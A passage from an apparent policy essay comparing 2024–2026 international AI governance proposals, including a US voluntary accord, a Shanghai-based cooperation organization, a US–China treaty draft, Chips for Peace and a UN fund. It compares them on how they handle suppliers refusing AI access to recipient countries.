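American companies have so far preferred to regulate themselves. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In an essay earlier that month, Pachocki had called for voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies (Mink, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). Recipients could accept enforcement by an international body if they had seats on it.

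China has made recipients a better offer of membership. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia and Laos among them. All three abstained on the arms treaty, as did China. By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia followed within two weeks, Sputnik reported. The organization's aims include wider access to AI and help for developing countries, but not reviewing a supplier's refusals. China's draft export controls would be an early test of whether members can question their host's decisions.

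In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, published a draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and track chips, but existing AI applications would stay available. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 plan by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, would have the United States and its allies regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of AI with other countries, and withhold chips from states that might undermine the rules. Also in 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI to give poorer countries computing power and training.

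| Proposal | Who judges | Equal treatment | Who pays for a refusal | Duties and interests | Who decides the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limits | Not settled | Same number for all developers; silent on buyers | Not covered | Binds suppliers' own models | Developers at first |
| White House accord | The companies | Not covered | Not covered | Voluntary duties for suppliers | The companies and one government |
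| World AI Cooperation Organization | No judge of refusals | A general aim of fairness | Not covered | Access and training; no limits on suppliers | Its member states |
| Treaty led by the US and China | Inspectors | Same limits for all; existing uses protected | Not covered | Strict limits on suppliers | Mainly the two largest suppliers |
| Chips for Peace | The allied suppliers | Favours states that accept the rules | Not covered | Limits on suppliers, shared benefits | The allies |
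| UN fund for AI | No judge of refusals | Need, rather than alliance | Indirectly, by paying for alternatives | Serves recipients only | UN members and donors |

No proposal in the table requires a supplier to pay when it refuses a recipient, and India's most specific complaint about the arms treaty was the same omission. This gap would be one of the easier ones to fill, because a supplier can give a refund without handing over a dangerous model. Agreeing on membership will be harder. The White House accord covers leading American developers but gives recipients no say, while the Shanghai organization has many recipients but lacks the largest supplier. Combining them would require the United States to accept rules on which Laos could vote and China to let foreign inspectors into Alibaba's data centres.
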